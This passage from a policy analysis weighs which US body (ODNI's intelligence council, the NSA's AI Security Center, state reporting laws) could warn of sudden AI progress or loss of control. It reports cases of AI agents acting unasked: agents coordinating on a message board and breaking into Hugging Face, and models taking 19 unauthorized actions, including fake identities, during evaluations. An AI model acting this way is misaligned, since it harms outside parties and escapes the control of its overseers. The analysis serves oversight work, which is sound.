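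California's reporting requirement does not cover research speed as such. The California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company whose agents had doubled the pace of its research would have to report the change only if its own assessment linked it to that kind of harm, and then only in a summary. Anthropic's August report discussed automated research as a source of catastrophic risk, so a summary of a similar report could reach California. Other companies may assess automated research differently.

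Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The California Legislature requires each report to give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Late changes to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California State Assembly (2025). A laboratory does not have to file an incident report about a sudden advance that has hurt no one.

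CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, but that California will share them with legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed. The law allows but does not require the state to pass the reports to the federal government. From 2027 the emergency office will also publish an annual summary, but it will be of little use for warning because it will combine the incidents and omit company names.

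The federal government could change this without a new act of Congress. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the emergency office may accept a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own, and that developers who comply with the federal standard would satisfy the state's requirement. A federal agency that wrote a suitable standard could then receive the reports first. Those reports would still cover incidents, so the agency would need another way to detect rapid progress.

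New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, it will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If a model is out of control, that is much better than California's 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor might see some of what METR saw, but annual audits are too infrequent when a company can double its agents' success rate in seven months. Because all three are state laws, a federal warning office would need an arrangement with each state to get incident reports and audit results promptly.

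### Employees who come forward

An employee may know about an important advance months before any report mentions it. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. Including federal authorities helps because an engineer could report directly to the federal government. But many of the people who would first notice an acceleration are researchers with no safety duties, and the California State Assembly notes that the bill's final changes removed contractors from the protection. Fast progress is also neither a violation nor, by itself, a specific danger, so employees who report only that may not be protected.

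The rules for keeping an employee's tip depend on which federal agency receives it. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies keep information about a US person with that person's consent, and the company also counts as a US person. If an engineer passes on the company's secrets without its consent, an intelligence agency could keep the tip only if it fell into another of the order's categories, such as information needed to protect people's safety. The Commerce Department would not face that problem, because the order's collection rules apply to intelligence agencies.

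### Making companies answer

The federal government has tried once to compel AI companies to report on their work. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense, to require reports from companies training very large models. For most models, the requirement applied to training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models behave dangerously. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which would have included training planned for the next six months. The department never finalized the rule, and the original requirement ended when President Trump revoked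 Biden's AI order.

Biden's requirement had a major advantage over today's voluntary framework because it applied to training rather than release, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model to itself. But it would probably have missed the main change at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so reports on the size of training runs would have shown nothing unusual. A new rule would need to make companies report on the research itself, including how much of it agents do and how internal models score on a fixed set of tests.

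A regular reporting requirement would also need a firm legal basis. Critics of the 2023 requirement argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure production of goods the country needs, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise software. The act's main powers also lapse unless Congress renews them. Executive Order 14409 does not itself rule out a reporting requirement. It says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, and it doesn't mention reporting. A president who wanted regular reports could ask Congress for a law specifying which figures companies must report and which agency would receive them.

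Congress can already demand information. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic, which could give a committee the unredacted version of METR's assessment. A subpoena would be a good way to find out what the company knew in October 2026 but a poor way to follow later events, because it usually produces existing records and a warning office would need new figures every month.

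## Could the National Intelligence Council or an ODNI mission center own it?

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) has the strongest formal claim to own warning of AI progress. The DNI is the president's principal intelligence adviser, leads the work on foreign AI, and can ask other departments for what they know. But the DNI's office, ODNI, has lost nearly half its staff since January 2025. The cuts were especially deep in the National Intelligence Council, which would naturally write a warning.

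### How the council reaches a judgement

The council consists of senior analysts called national intelligence officers. Each covers a region, such as East Asia, or a subject, such as cyber threats. They come from the intelligence agencies or from outside government, and the DNI can dismiss them at will. They find out what the agencies think about a question and write it down, including any disagreements, but they don't run spies or satellites themselves.

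The council's most formal product is a National Intelligence Estimate. An officer starts by drawing up terms of reference, which list the main questions, name the drafters and set a schedule. An analyst, often on loan from an agency, writes the draft. Other council members criticize it, and outside experts sometimes read it. Analysts from the agencies then go through the text together line by line, arguing over the wording and how much confidence each judgement deserves. Finally, the agency heads meet to approve the estimate, and the DNI chairs the meeting. An agency that still disagrees can put its dissent in the text.

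The council's vice chairman told the Senate inquiry into prewar intelligence on Iraq, whose report was published in 2004, that estimates typically took three to six months and that 60 days would be very fast. The Iraq estimate took less than three weeks because senators wanted to read it before voting on the war.

The council has quicker formats for narrower questions. For a "sense of the community" memorandum, an officer polls the agencies and reports the result in a few pages. A president can also set a deadline, as Biden did in May 2021 when he gave the agencies 90 days to report on the origins of COVID-19. Four agencies and the council leaned toward natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One agency leaned toward a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence, and others would not choose. The report was frustrating, but it showed Biden how divided the experts were.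 An honest paper on whether AI has begun to automate its own research might show a similar division.

Recorded dissents are most valuable when the specialists are in the minority. In 2002 most agencies thought Iraq was buying aluminum tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which has centrifuge experts in its laboratories, thought the tubes were probably for something else. It was right, and the estimate includes its dissent, but the majority view shaped the public case for war. CAISI's testers could be in a weaker position in an argument about AI. The Energy Department has an intelligence office that takes part in writing estimates, while CAISI belongs to no intelligence agency and would have no vote.

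An urgent judgement can go into the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary prepared for the president and a few senior officials, without waiting for an estimate. According to ODNI's *Leadership*, one official, Trent Maul, runs both the brief and the council. Maul also manages the list of priorities that guides what the agencies collect, and routinely represents ODNI at National Security Council meetings of departments' deputy heads. If a national intelligence officer became convinced that a Chinese laboratory had made a major advance, Maul could put the judgement in the next morning's brief and push the agencies to find out more.

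### What a mission center can do that the council cannot

National intelligence officers write papers and run meetings. Unlike a mission center, they don't have enough people to watch a long list of indicators every day.

The National Counterterrorism Center is the best example. Congress established it in law in 2004, after investigators found that the CIA and the FBI had each known parts of the September 11 plot. Its analysts read foreign and domestic reporting side by side, keep the government's central database of known and suspected international terrorists, and staff an operations center around the clock. Jay Clayton, who became DNI in August 2026, told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) in written answers before his confirmation hearing that the center has a unique duty under the law "to integrate all intelligence possessed or acquired by the federal government" on terrorist threats.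 A center with the same authority for AI could give one group of analysts intercepts about Chinese chip purchases, CAISI's test results and California's risk summaries.

ODNI's counterproliferation center, which opened in 2005, is closer in subject to AI. Nuclear and biological weapons programs, like AI projects, buy equipment that also has ordinary commercial uses, so evidence about them is scattered among export records, intercepts and the opinions of laboratory scientists. The center's job was to get the agencies to collect and analyze that evidence together.

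The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center is probably the most realistic model. President Obama created it in 2015, after North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures. Several agencies were reporting on cyberattacks, but none was responsible for giving policymakers a single account of what had happened and who had done it. Today's arrangements for AI have much the same gap. The center was meant to have only about 50 people and to collect no intelligence itself.

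ODNI has since dissolved the counterproliferation and cyber centers, along with one for foreign influence operations, in a change that Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced in August 2025. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reported that their functions went to the council and to ODNI's Mission Integration directorate, which Maul now heads. The counterterrorism center remains open. Tucker's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* described plans to reduce or close it too, but officials said in July 2026 that the year's cuts had not affected it much.

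Clayton is unlikely to build a new center on his own initiative. He told senators at his July hearing that ODNI should be "fairly lean" and play "a board of directors role," according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand urged him to restore the three dissolved centers, he promised only to assess whether the work needed more resources, focus or coordination.

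Congress might also narrow what a center could do. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would let the counterterrorism center receive intelligence on domestic terrorism only to help it understand international terrorism. The bill would also deny the DNI any police or subpoena powers or "internal security functions," as the law already does for the CIA's director. The committee does not mention AI in either provision, but both conflict with the idea of an ODNI center that watches American companies.

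### Thirty-two years of a warning officer

The council once had an officer who worked only on warning. The director of central intelligence, who then led all the agencies, created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning in 1979. American analysts had failed to foresee the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, and the House Intelligence Committee wanted one official answerable for warning. The officer had a small staff, worked with warning specialists in the main agencies, and could challenge the officers responsible for each region.

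Charles Allen held the post in the summer of 1990, as Iraqi troops gathered near Kuwait. On July 25 he warned of an attack, putting the chance at about 60%. On August 1 he warned that it was imminent, and Iraq invaded the next day. Many regional specialists had thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing, and Arab leaders had told President Bush the same. Despite Allen's warnings, the United States did little to deter the invasion.

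James Clapper, as DNI, abolished the post in 2011. That left warning to the officers for each region and subject, on the principle that every analyst has a duty to warn.

John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, in *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), favor dedicated specialists because ordinary analysts spend most of their time on current events, get little training in warning methods, and have past judgements of their own to defend. Grabo held a similar view. The counterargument is that a regional expert is better at judging whether something odd is dangerous, and that an officer whose only job is warning may warn too often. Richard Betts doubted in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganizing the agencies would prevent many failures, because leaders often receive a warning and don't act on it. Allen's experience supports both Betts and the advocates of specialists, since Allen was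 a warning specialist who saw the invasion coming when others did not, but his warning made little difference.

For AI, the specialists have the better argument, because warning can be every analyst's duty only if each possible surprise falls within some analyst's subject. A Chinese breakthrough could fall to the officer for East Asia or cyber threats, or to whoever follows technology, but a sudden acceleration of AI progress inside an American company falls to none of them.

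### An office at little more than half its size

ODNI had just under 2,000 employees when Trump returned to office in January 2025. By August it had about 1,500, and Gabbard announced that another 200 would go, according to Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025). It had about 1,300 when she left in June 2026. Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no national security experience, then ran the office for about 40 days and cut it further. The administration told Congress in July that about 200 people had left since June 1, some of them probably under Gabbard, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). The exact size of the workforce is classified, and these figures come from several sources that do not fully agree. Many of those who left still work for the government, because ODNI borrows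 much of its staff from other agencies and sent them back.

The cuts have serious defenders. ODNI said in 2025 that it had become "bloated" and distracted by tasks outside its mandate. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, told The Washington Times (2026) that he had long wanted to shrink the office, if not eliminate it. Mike Casey, who ran ODNI's counterintelligence center and was once the committee's Democratic staff director, agrees that some parts had grown too big, but he objects that "they haven't really rethought the things it does, they've just fired people" (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*).

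The council's troubles began with a dispute over one short memorandum. In March 2025 Trump used an eighteenth-century wartime law to deport Venezuelans, saying that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. The council judged in the memorandum the next month that the government probably was not directing the gang. FBI analysts partly dissented, believing that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. Joe Kent, then Gabbard's acting chief of staff, pressed analysts to rework the memorandum so that critics could not use it against her or the president. In May, after it became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chairman, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

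Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence, and officials accused the two of political bias. Democrats on the intelligence committees said she had punished the pair for an unwelcome finding. The public evidence favors the Democrats' reading, mainly because Kent's emails about rewriting the paper came out, while ODNI never published proof of the alleged bias. Gabbard also moved the council from CIA headquarters to ODNI's own building, closer to her but farther from the analysts it relies on.

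Gabbard later abolished the council's Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, a public forecast, published every four years, that looked about two decades ahead. ODNI said the draft of the next edition had broken analytic standards to promote a political agenda. The group covered technology, among other subjects, so the council lost the people most used to thinking about where AI might lead. Their forecasts were too slow and too general to serve as warnings, but they would have helped in deciding what to watch for.

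About 20 more people left or lost their places on the council in the summer of 2026, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. ODNI put the official who oversaw the council on leave. One US official told Lillis and colleagues that the council was "severely understaffed." Losing the China officer is especially bad for AI warning, since China is the rival most likely to surprise the US.

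Clayton has started to reverse some of this. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reported in October that Clayton had made sweeping changes to undo his two predecessors' work. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) says NBC News found in November that he was asking some people to return to ODNI after it had sent them back to their home agencies. No public data show how many have come back or whether any have gone to the council.

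### What Clayton has told the Senate about AI

Clayton answered 193 numbered questions in writing before his hearing, and five were about AI. All five concerned how the intelligence agencies themselves use AI or how they treat the companies that supply it. Clayton promised to test AI systems thoroughly and called AI "an aid, not a replacement" for human analysts. He warned that it can reflect bias, invent facts and create false confidence. Asked about science and technology, he said the agencies needed to identify threats from adversaries who use new technology against the United States.

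In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*, Senator Michael Bennet asked Clayton to support a bill that would quickly get the agencies' analysis of how adversaries use advanced AI to Congress and the right officials. Clayton agreed to work with the committee so that both would have "the best possible intelligence" on the subject, but he did not endorse the bill.

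Bennet also asked whether he would restore the council by appointing a qualified chair and recruiting good officers, and whether he would bring back the Strategic Futures Group. Clayton said he did not yet know the details but would review the council and make sure it met its legal duties. Before the hearing, he had answered "yes" when asked to keep operating the offices that the law requires, which include the council. The law does not require a futures group or an officer for AI.

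No senator asked how ODNI would find out about a sudden advance toward AGI, and Clayton did not raise the subject. He gave these answers in July, before he became the country's intelligence chief and before Trump made him co-leader of the Super Intelligence Force, so they are weak evidence of what he thinks about AI now. They do show that the senators who questioned him thought of AI mostly as something the agencies would buy.

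### The case for putting warning here

The council can draw on more kinds of evidence than any other candidate. A judgment about a Chinese laboratory might depend on an intercepted message, a satellite photograph of a data center, a smuggler's invoice and a test of the laboratory's latest public model. The NSA, CAISI and the Energy Department would each start with one or two of these. The council's job is to combine them, and it has spent fifty years telling presidents how sure the agencies are.

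The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, would give the council a larger role in technology. Its memorandum for the incoming Trump administration, *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, recommends that the DNI first have the council and ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies work out which technologies will matter most. The two offices would then produce regular "net assessments" of those technologies, comparing American capabilities with foreign ones to find gaps. The offices would consult private companies at home and in allied countries, and brief Congress and the public every year.

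The CIA, the NSA and other agencies would also move intelligence-gathering resources toward the technologies the council identified, and some of those technologies would rise to the top two tiers of the government's intelligence priorities. The project also wants the council to keep a library of good unclassified research from outside government. It argues that private analysts are already ahead of the agencies on subjects such as Chinese chip production.

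The comparison is the most useful part of this proposal for AI warning. Nobody can say whether China is catching up without knowing how good the best American models are, including the unreleased ones, so a net assessment would give the council a reason to ask about them. But the proposal aims to help the United States compete, so the assessment would not necessarily cover loss of control at an American company. The assessment would also appear only once a year, and the council would need something much faster between editions.

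Supporters also point to the DNI's direct access to the president. In July 2026 that access looked weak. Lillis and colleagues reported that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was already acting as Trump's main intelligence adviser, and that Pulte had given way to him after a shouting match over what to declassify. Clayton seems better placed on AI. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) portrayed him in October as a valued figure in the administration's AI policy. But that influence belongs more to him than to ODNI, so the next DNI might not have it.

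Clayton could appoint a national intelligence officer for AI warning without waiting for Congress. The officer would need perhaps a dozen people, control of a list of indicators, and a standing right to put an item in the President's Daily Brief. A mission center would be stronger, because it could watch more indicators and might have a legal right to other departments' data. But it would need money, staff and probably a law, all of which are hard to get for an office Congress is trying to shrink.

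### Too few people who understand the models

ODNI has few senior officials who could evaluate a frontier model themselves. Allison Curran, its chief AI officer, is an analytical chemist with experience in technology policy and venture capital. Ricky Gill, who heads the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, is a lawyer who previously covered South and Central Asia at the White House. Maul has spent his career in military intelligence. None of their official biographies mentions a background in machine learning.

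Defenders of the council would reply that it has never needed its own laboratory. It had no centrifuges in 2002, but could have reached the right answer by listening to the people who did. CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department could lend it specialists. Clayton told Bennet in writing that analysts should check an allied spy service's sources, access, assumptions and possible bias, and separate what the ally believes from what the United States can verify. The same test would work well on an AI company's account of its own progress.

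That reply is right in principle, but it assumes specialists are willing to move to ODNI. Lillis and colleagues found that ODNI, once a sought-after posting, is now one people avoid, and that staff fear the next round of cuts. A machine learning expert at the NSA has little reason to move there until that changes.

### Too slow for AI

At the pace OpenAI has reported for its agents, an estimate that took six months could be out of date before the agency heads approved it.

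The council could get around this by writing one full estimate as a baseline. The estimate would set out the possible routes to dangerous capabilities, the indicators for each, and where the agencies disagree. An officer would then send short memoranda whenever an indicator moved, and the agencies would argue only about what had changed. Congress could start the process by ordering an estimate on AI, as it did for Chinese biotechnology.

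Speed is probably the easiest of the council's problems to fix, and its habit of reasoning from precedent may be harder. On September 19, 1962, the council's predecessors judged in a special estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because doing so would not fit past Soviet practice. An American spy plane photographed the missiles 25 days later. Analysts who have watched AI improve steadily for years could make the same mistake about a sudden jump, even if they wrote faster.

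### Facing the wrong way

Clayton wrote to the Senate that 63% of the President's Daily Brief relied on a single surveillance power, Section 702, which had lapsed by then. Section 702 covers only foreigners outside the United States, and an office whose best material comes from foreign communications will tend to focus on China when it assesses AI.

Congress gave the counterterrorism center access to both foreign and domestic information, and it could do the same for another part of ODNI. The limits on domestic collection would still apply, but the DNI could lawfully use information that other departments already had. Senator Ron Wyden asked Clayton whether ODNI should open offices in departments that have no intelligence agency of their own. Clayton said he would look at whether those departments were getting enough support and whether more offices were needed. Placing an ODNI officer beside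 CAISI's testers at the Commerce Department would be a cheap way to connect ODNI with CAISI.

Clayton's other answers suggest he would be cautious about going further. He called domestic terrorism "a domestic law enforcement concern, not a foreign intelligence matter," and stressed that intelligence support to the police should have a foreign connection. By the same reasoning, ODNI would warn about a stolen American model but not about one improving itself in California. A president would probably have to order the DNI, in writing, to cover both.

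### Pressure from above

A warning about AI could be unwelcome at the White House. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Trump has dismissed intelligence analysis on subjects including North Korea's nuclear policy and Iran's likely reaction to being attacked. National intelligence officers know that Collins was fired, and they have no more job security than he did.

ODNI's defenders can point to formal protections against political pressure. The law requires estimates to include dissenting views, and an ombudsman hears complaints from analysts who think somebody has distorted their work. Clayton promised the Senate that he would never change an assessment for political reasons or replace the analysts' judgement with his own, and that he would tell the intelligence committees if any senior official did so. Other possible owners also have political appointees above them, so moving the job would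 not remove the pressure.

*Estimating the estimators*, an August 2026 essay on intelligence history, is much less hopeful. It compares the mood after Clayton's hearing with that of communist states, where analysts learned not to contradict doctrine. Clayton had said that Joe Biden was "certified" as president after the 2020 election, but would not say that Biden had won it. The essay argues that this can hardly have encouraged employees who watched to tell powerful people the truth. The comparison is overdone, since American analysts can still complain to an inspector general and to Congress. But an analyst deciding whether to sign an alarming paper about AI will give more weight to what happened to colleagues in 2025 than to promises in a questionnaire.

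Congress could make a warning harder to suppress by requiring ODNI to send any formal judgement on AI, including dissents, to the intelligence committees on the day it goes to the president. Congress could also give the officer responsible a fixed term, so that a DNI who disliked a finding would need a reason to dismiss that officer.

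## Could the NSA's AI Security Center own it?

The NSA has a more formal role in judging American AI models than any other agency. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as covered frontier models. But the agency that owns warning would have to watch for much more than hacking. The order also doesn't mention the AI Security Center, which mostly helps people protect AI systems from spies and saboteurs.

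### What the center does

The Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reports that General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the center in September 2023, when the armed forces and intelligence agencies were adopting more AI. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center* says an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem. The center would bring the agency's AI security projects together and work with companies, national laboratories, universities and some foreign partners, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*.

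Congress put the center into law in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* reproduces the provision, which places the center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, an office that works with defense contractors and other companies. The center must write guidance on how to stop people from manipulating AI systems or extracting information about them, and promote safe AI adoption among defense contractors and the managers of national security systems.

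The law also gives the center any other functions that the NSA's director considers appropriate, so a director could have it warn of AI progress without a new act of Congress. A later director could close the center as early as December 2027, three years after the law passed, after giving the intelligence committees six months' notice and the reasons.

The center's newest legal task is closer to warning. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the center's guidance on theft must identify which parts of the AI supply chain and development process would help a foreign state advance if it obtained them. Writing that guidance requires understanding what drives progress at the frontier. The NSA may work on it with companies that volunteer and lend them computing power.

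Little is public about the center's staff, including its size. Tahira Mammen, a mathematician who joined the NSA in 2005 and spent more than a decade in computer network operations, became the center's acting chief in December 2023, according to a profile by INSA, an intelligence industry association. The center's published work is mostly advice, such as the joint guidance the NSA released in May 2025 on securing the data used to train and run AI.

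The center's work came closest to loss of control in October 2026, when it joined CAISI and other agencies in publishing ten practices for handling "control incidents." The NSA (2026) defines these as cases in which AI agents take significant real-world actions that their user did not intend, such as breaking into a system or moving sensitive data out of it. The guidance covers how to plan for, recognize, contain, and report such incidents. It is only advice, so it doesn't guarantee that the center will hear about any incident.

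The NSA renamed its AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The agency uses "super intelligence" for the AI agents that organizations already test and use, so the new name is not evidence that the center watches for AI far beyond human ability.

The center's place in the agency may soon change too. General Joshua Rudd, who runs both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, told staff in September that he was replacing the existing directorates with five divisions, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the divisions should be fully working by January, but that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was still unknown. The new AI division could be a better home for warning than the AI Security Center, since it will have its own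 chief and presumably a wider remit. Rudd's main aim, though, is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster.

### The NSA's other way of learning about AI

The AI Security Center belongs to the cybersecurity side of the NSA. The signals intelligence side intercepts foreign communications, and its hacking unit, formerly called Tailored Access Operations, breaks into foreign networks. If a Chinese laboratory made a breakthrough and kept it secret, the NSA would be much more likely to learn of it from an intercepted message than from the center's work.

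Intelligence collectors and model testers could help each other. An intercept might show a Chinese engineer boasting that an internal model can run a month of experiments alone, and the testers could judge whether to believe it. Nakasone wanted the center to draw on foreign intelligence from the start. Rudd's reorganization could make such cooperation harder by putting China and AI in separate divisions, much as analysts of the Soviet Union and Latin America worked separately before the Cuban missile crisis.

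For American AI, the NSA has to rely on what companies agree to show. Executive Order 14409 deals with that part of the problem.

### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to set up the arrangement within 60 days, by August 1, 2026. The Pentagon was to act through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. All three had to consult several White House officials and NIST.

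The officials had to start with a benchmark, a classified set of tests that measures how good an AI model is at advanced cyber tasks. They then had to set a threshold on the benchmark, above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials. The order's grammar makes it somewhat unclear whether this means setting the threshold or deciding which models pass it. Most commentators assume that the director at least decides which models pass.

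A company has no say in whether the NSA assesses its model. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, says in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that a company can decline the program but not the label. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company may not learn how its model scored.

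The program is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," chosen jointly by the company and the government. These partners get the model early so they can fix their own security weaknesses before criminals and foreign spies can use the model. Anthropic had already done something similar when it gave 150 organizations and people in cyber defense a preview of Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws. Because the partners get a model before the public does, officials could see it well over a month before its general release.

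An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days. President Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their models. For the government, then, 30 days was a compromise between security and speed, and nobody appears to have chosen it as the time needed to understand a model.

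Section 3 ends by disclaiming any power to require licenses. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the president could not have created a licensing system anyway without a law authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

### What the government delivered in August

A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official's statement did not cover the classified benchmark, and no one has publicly confirmed that the benchmark or its threshold is finished.

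On August 4 the White House briefed companies on the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and Fortune's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) also lists Microsoft and several smaller firms. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The government has not published a list of participants, so the public can't tell which companies have since handed over a model under the framework.

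Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on it. They told Axios, for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that it defines a covered model as one that is closed, state of the art and a national security risk, without clearly defining the last two terms. This definition is much looser than one based on a classified test score, and it is unclear how the two fit together. Several officials, rather than one office, take part in each review. The government asked companies to send models that were as close to release as possible.

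Submitted models have to stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access during the review. Nolan thinks this means a company's own staff might have to stop or restrict their use of the model. If so, the framework would interrupt internal deployment for up to 30 days, but it still wouldn't show officials how the company had used the model before the review.

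Companies could not scan or photograph the final document at the August meeting, so they were working largely from memory a month later, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). They still did not know exactly how to contact the government or who would review their models. One person familiar with the process said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government trusting companies to recognize one when they built it. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still secret in October.

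### How voluntary is it?

The administration has other ways to influence a company that doesn't want to cooperate. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It got approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the program "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agrees, from the other side of politics.

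OpenAI complied but objected to making such government access "the long-term default," according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

This pressure has mixed effects on warning. It makes government testers more likely to get a powerful model before the public does. But a company that fears losing permission to sell its product has a good reason to show officials only the finished model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that participating companies could face more probing questions about how they designed, trained and tested their models. A warning office would want those answers, and companies would be more likely to answer frankly if their answers could not delay a launch.

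### What a hacking benchmark would miss

In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a model in January and puts it to work on AI research. By March the model is doing most of the experiments for its successor. The company plans to give it to trusted partners on June 1, so it submits the model in early May. The NSA tests the model and designates it as covered. Officials now know that it is good at hacking, but this is four months after it began to change the pace of the company's research, and they may know nothing about the successor. If the company had kept the model to itself, officials might never have seen it.

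Earlier access would solve only part of this. A cyber benchmark does not test whether a model can choose a promising experiment or improve a training method. METR needed interviews, usage data and records of computing power to estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work, and a cyber benchmark score could not have replaced any of them.

The benchmark measures what a model can do, but loss of control also depends on what a model tends to do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the start to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another, which grew into a message board where they shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. A test of hacking skill might have shown that these agents could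 break into a company, but not that they would organize themselves to do so without being asked.

A good cybersecurity tester might still notice problems with control. In July, during cybersecurity evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, two American models took 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations, including setting up fake identities. Those tests produced some of the year's best evidence about control. NSA testers could see similar behavior if they gave models enough freedom and read the logs afterward, but the order doesn't require them to look for it or report it. The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

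Foreign models fall almost entirely outside the framework. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," two of the best Chinese models. Chinese laboratories have no reason to seek the American government's approval, and the framework excludes open models, which include most of China's best. The NSA can partly get around this because the order tells it to assess "AI models," not just American ones, and anyone can download and test an open model. Testing would show how good China's released models are, but the NSA would have to go back to interception to learn about unreleased ones.

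### Is hacking skill a fair guide to general progress?

The best argument for using cyber skill as a proxy for broader AI progress is Anthropic's experience with Mythos. According to Breaking Defense, the company did not set out to build a hacking tool and discovered the model's potential afterward. Finding and exploiting a flaw in unfamiliar software takes many of the same abilities as other difficult technical work, such as reading a lot of code, forming a theory, testing it and trying something else when it fails. A sudden jump in cyber scores would therefore be good evidence that a model's broader abilities had improved. Testers can also check relatively easily whether a model has broken into a system, so they have less to argue about than they would in judging a research paper.

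The same feature makes hacking skill a biased measure of progress toward AGI. AI companies can train models very effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so models may improve faster at these tasks than at open-ended work. OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgement in the autumn of 2026, while GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. An office that relied on cyber scores might announce AGI too early.

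It could also miss real progress. A company could train a model for biology or AI research and leave out much of the material on hacking, or add safeguards that make the model refuse cyber tasks. The model's cyber score would then understate its general ability.

In any case, a threshold discards most of the information in the test scores. If the threshold is 50 and successive models from one company score 35, 48, 61 and 90, the NSA will give the third and fourth models the same designation, even though the last jump is by far the largest. Once every new frontier model passes the threshold, the designation will provide almost no information about progress. The scores themselves would be a useful indicator if the NSA kept the same tests over time and passed the results to whoever owned warning, who could compare them with evidence about research and control.

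### Why the NSA might still be a good choice

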